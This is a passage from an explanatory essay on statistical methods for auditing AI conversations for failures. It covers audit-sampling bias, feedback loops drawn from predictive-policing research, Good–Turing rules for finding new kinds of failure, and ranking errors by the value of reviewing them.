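The method's estimates had low bias but varied widely, because only 120 audits represent most of the pool and the method does not reuse results from earlier years. The root mean squared error, which combines bias and spread, was 34.2% for the first binned version, compared with 21.5% for the greedy method and 10.5% for the greedy method with 10% random audits and a model-based estimate. A team that needs the best guess for a single year should probably choose the last of these. Henderson and colleagues reject it for the tax agency because nothing guarantees that its bias will stay small. Averaging over many years tends to cancel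 out chance errors but does not remove a persistent bias.

They also used a version of Thompson sampling to find people with high incomes in US census data. It earned about as much reward as the binned method, but its model-based estimates had a bias of 9.7, compared with 0.2 for one version of the binned method. When they simulated each selection step 1,000 times to estimate the selection probabilities, about 75% of the estimates were zero.

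Henderson and colleagues suggest that online platforms could use the same approach to remove the worst content while estimating how much of it there is, which is close to auditing an AI model. But their simulation replays past tax returns, so it can't show how people would respond to a new audit policy, and it doesn't model deterrence. It also assumes every audit costs the same and caps the largest 1% of amounts, although a few extreme cases may matter most to an auditor of AI failures. The comparison may also favour the binned method, because its grid of settings had 480 combinations, while the grids for the greedy and upper-confidence rules had eight each.

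The largest difference is how common the failures are. Almost half of the random tax audits found at least $200 of underreported tax. In the running example, 120 conversations chosen at random would contain no failures 84% of the time. An audit team using the binned method would therefore need a far larger random sample.

### When discoveries decide where to look

Biased estimates can do more damage when they determine what is audited next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software that sends police to places with many recorded crimes. Its model is an urn of red and black balls, with each colour representing one of two neighbourhoods. Each day, a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits that neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

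If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of visits to the first neighbourhood is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so the urn can't be used to learn that the rates are equal. If a visit has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the other, all visits eventually go to the second. Ensign and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Dividing police between two areas in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to one area, but the simulation converged on sending them all there.

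The error is to count discoveries without accounting for visits. If police visit one neighbourhood nine times as often as another with the same crime rate, they will discover nine times as many crimes there. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding records in proportion to the chance of a visit. If police go to one neighbourhood 90% of the time, the software discards 90% of the crimes they discover there. They point out that weighting each discovery by the inverse of the visit rate, which is again Horvitz–Thompson estimation, would also correct the error.

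A Bayesian histogram avoids this simple form of the loop by dividing failure counts by exposure, so a bin that auditors read nine times as often does not look nine times worse. Sending every reviewer to the worse of two bins can also be reasonable. Ensign and colleagues want police presence to be proportional to crime, but a team that wants to find the most failures and can read only one bin should choose the bin with a rate of 11 over the bin with a rate of 10. It would still be wrong to conclude from the resulting counts that the other bin is safe.

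User reports can bring the loop back, because nobody knows how much exposure they represent. Suppose two bins have each had eight audits that found no failures, and users then report three failures from one of them. If the team adds these to the bin's failures without changing its exposure, the bin's estimated rate rises from 0.43 to 3.0 and its chance of another audit rises from 0.8% to 43%. But the reports may come from 100,000 conversations. In that case, even if users report only a tenth of failures, the three reports suggest a rate of 0.3 per 1,000, which is a tenth of the audit price.

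This becomes a loop if audits also lead to more reports. For example, the developer might respond to the new audits by adding a prominent feedback button to that kind of conversation. More users would then report failures, which would raise the bin's estimate again and bring reviewers back more often, even though the model was no worse. Ensign and colleagues assume that residents report crimes at the true rate whatever the police do, and warn that their correction may fail if this is not true. Even under this assumption, adding reported crimes to the uncorrected urn weakened the loop but did not remove it.

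Auditors can still use reports to decide which bin to examine. They should then read a fresh random sample from that bin and enter only the sample's results in the histogram.

### Finding failures of a new kind

A count of failures gives credit for finding the same failure again, as the score in the airline replay did. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) studies a problem in which repeats don't count. Its example is a power grid with more than 100,000 possible faults, a few of which could cause a collapse. The operator uses several random generators to choose which faults to simulate, and has only minutes to find as many different dangerous faults as possible.

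Their rule scores each source by how likely it is to produce something new. For an audit bin, the score would be

(kinds of failure seen exactly once) / n + c √(ln(4t) / n)

where n is the number of conversations read from the bin, t is the number read from all bins and c is a constant. The first term counts only kinds that have appeared once in the whole record. The second is a bonus for bins that the team has read little. The team reads next from the bin with the highest score.

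The first term, the share of conversations with a kind of failure seen only once, is the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind. Suppose one kind of failure appears in a conversation with probability p. The chance that n conversations miss it and the next one contains it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Its average contribution to the first term is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same when p is small. Adding up these contributions over all kinds of failure gives the estimate.

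In the example at the start of this section, bin 7's eight failures share one cause, so its first term is zero. Bin 8 has a single new failure in 1,000 conversations, so its first term is 1 in 1,000. The twelve copied failures in bin 2 would not draw reviewers back, because that kind of failure has appeared more than once.

Bubeck and colleagues compared their rule with taking the sources in turn. The rule clearly found dangerous items faster in a simulation with seven sources, where the share of dangerous items ranged from 0.8% to 51.2%. For very large sources, their theory implies that taking turns needs twice as many draws as the best strategy to reduce undiscovered dangerous items to at most 0.8% of every source. Their rule matches the best strategy in the limit. The theory assumes that no dangerous item appears in more than one source, but one jailbreak can easily cause failures in several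 bins. The rule also did well in a simulation where the sources overlapped.

A poor early choice also does less harm here than in ordinary bandit problems. The team can find later what it misses this week, so as long as the kinds of failure stay the same, any reasonable method will eventually find as many of them as a better method would.

The bonus is a serious problem when failures are rare. In the seven-source simulation, the constant c was 0.5. After 1,000 conversations from each of two bins, the bonus would be about 47 per 1,000, far above bin 8's estimated 1 per 1,000. A team following the rule would split its reading almost evenly between the bins until it had read more than four million conversations from each. With c at 0.02, the smallest value in Bubeck and colleagues' experiments, the bonus would be about 1.9 per 1,000. They suggest a smaller constant when little remains to be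 found.

Li and colleagues address the related question of when to stop looking. They calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session reveals a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid however often the team checks it. They tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. With correct labels, the limit fell below 10% after 3,045 sessions on average. Using a cheaper, less accurate labeller and checking only some sessions against the correct labels cut the correct labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. A 10% chance per session of finding a new kind of failure is a loose standard, and the method assumes that the system and the mix of tasks stay the same.

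### Finding failures worth acting on

A new failure may still be of little use if nobody can fix it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, separate the chance that an answer is wrong from the value of reviewing it. They score each answer by

risk × ease of repair × impact / cost of review

The test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. The researchers had deliberately introduced errors into half of the answers. Reviewers could check 144 answers, or 20%.

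Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the 360 wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by review value left 60.0%, the lowest possible share, since 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of the wrong answers. The gap was larger after repairs, with 88.1% of wrong answers still uncorrected when ranking by risk and 71.6% when ranking by value. Ranking by risk caught about 43 errors that the available evidence could correct, while ranking by value caught about 102.

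Part of this gain came from catching easily corrected errors instead of serious ones. The value ranking caught nearly all the wrong numbers, which can be corrected from a table, but none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied. Park and colleagues found that, weighted by impact, the value ranking left 66.8% of errors unreviewed, compared with 54.9% for the risk ranking.

These results depend on scores for ease and impact that the researchers set by hand. Raising both components of the ease score by 0.2 for each type of error removed the advantage. The repairs also followed fixed rules, with no human reviewers, so the study can't show how many errors people would correct.

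An audit team could apply the same idea by multiplying each bin's drawn rate by the share of its failures that the developer can fix. If that share is 10% in bin 7 and 90% in bin 8, their true rates of 8 and 1 become 0.8 and 0.9, and bin 8 ranks slightly higher. But a failure may look impossible to fix only because nobody has studied enough examples of it, so the team should keep some reading time for severe failures with no known remedy.
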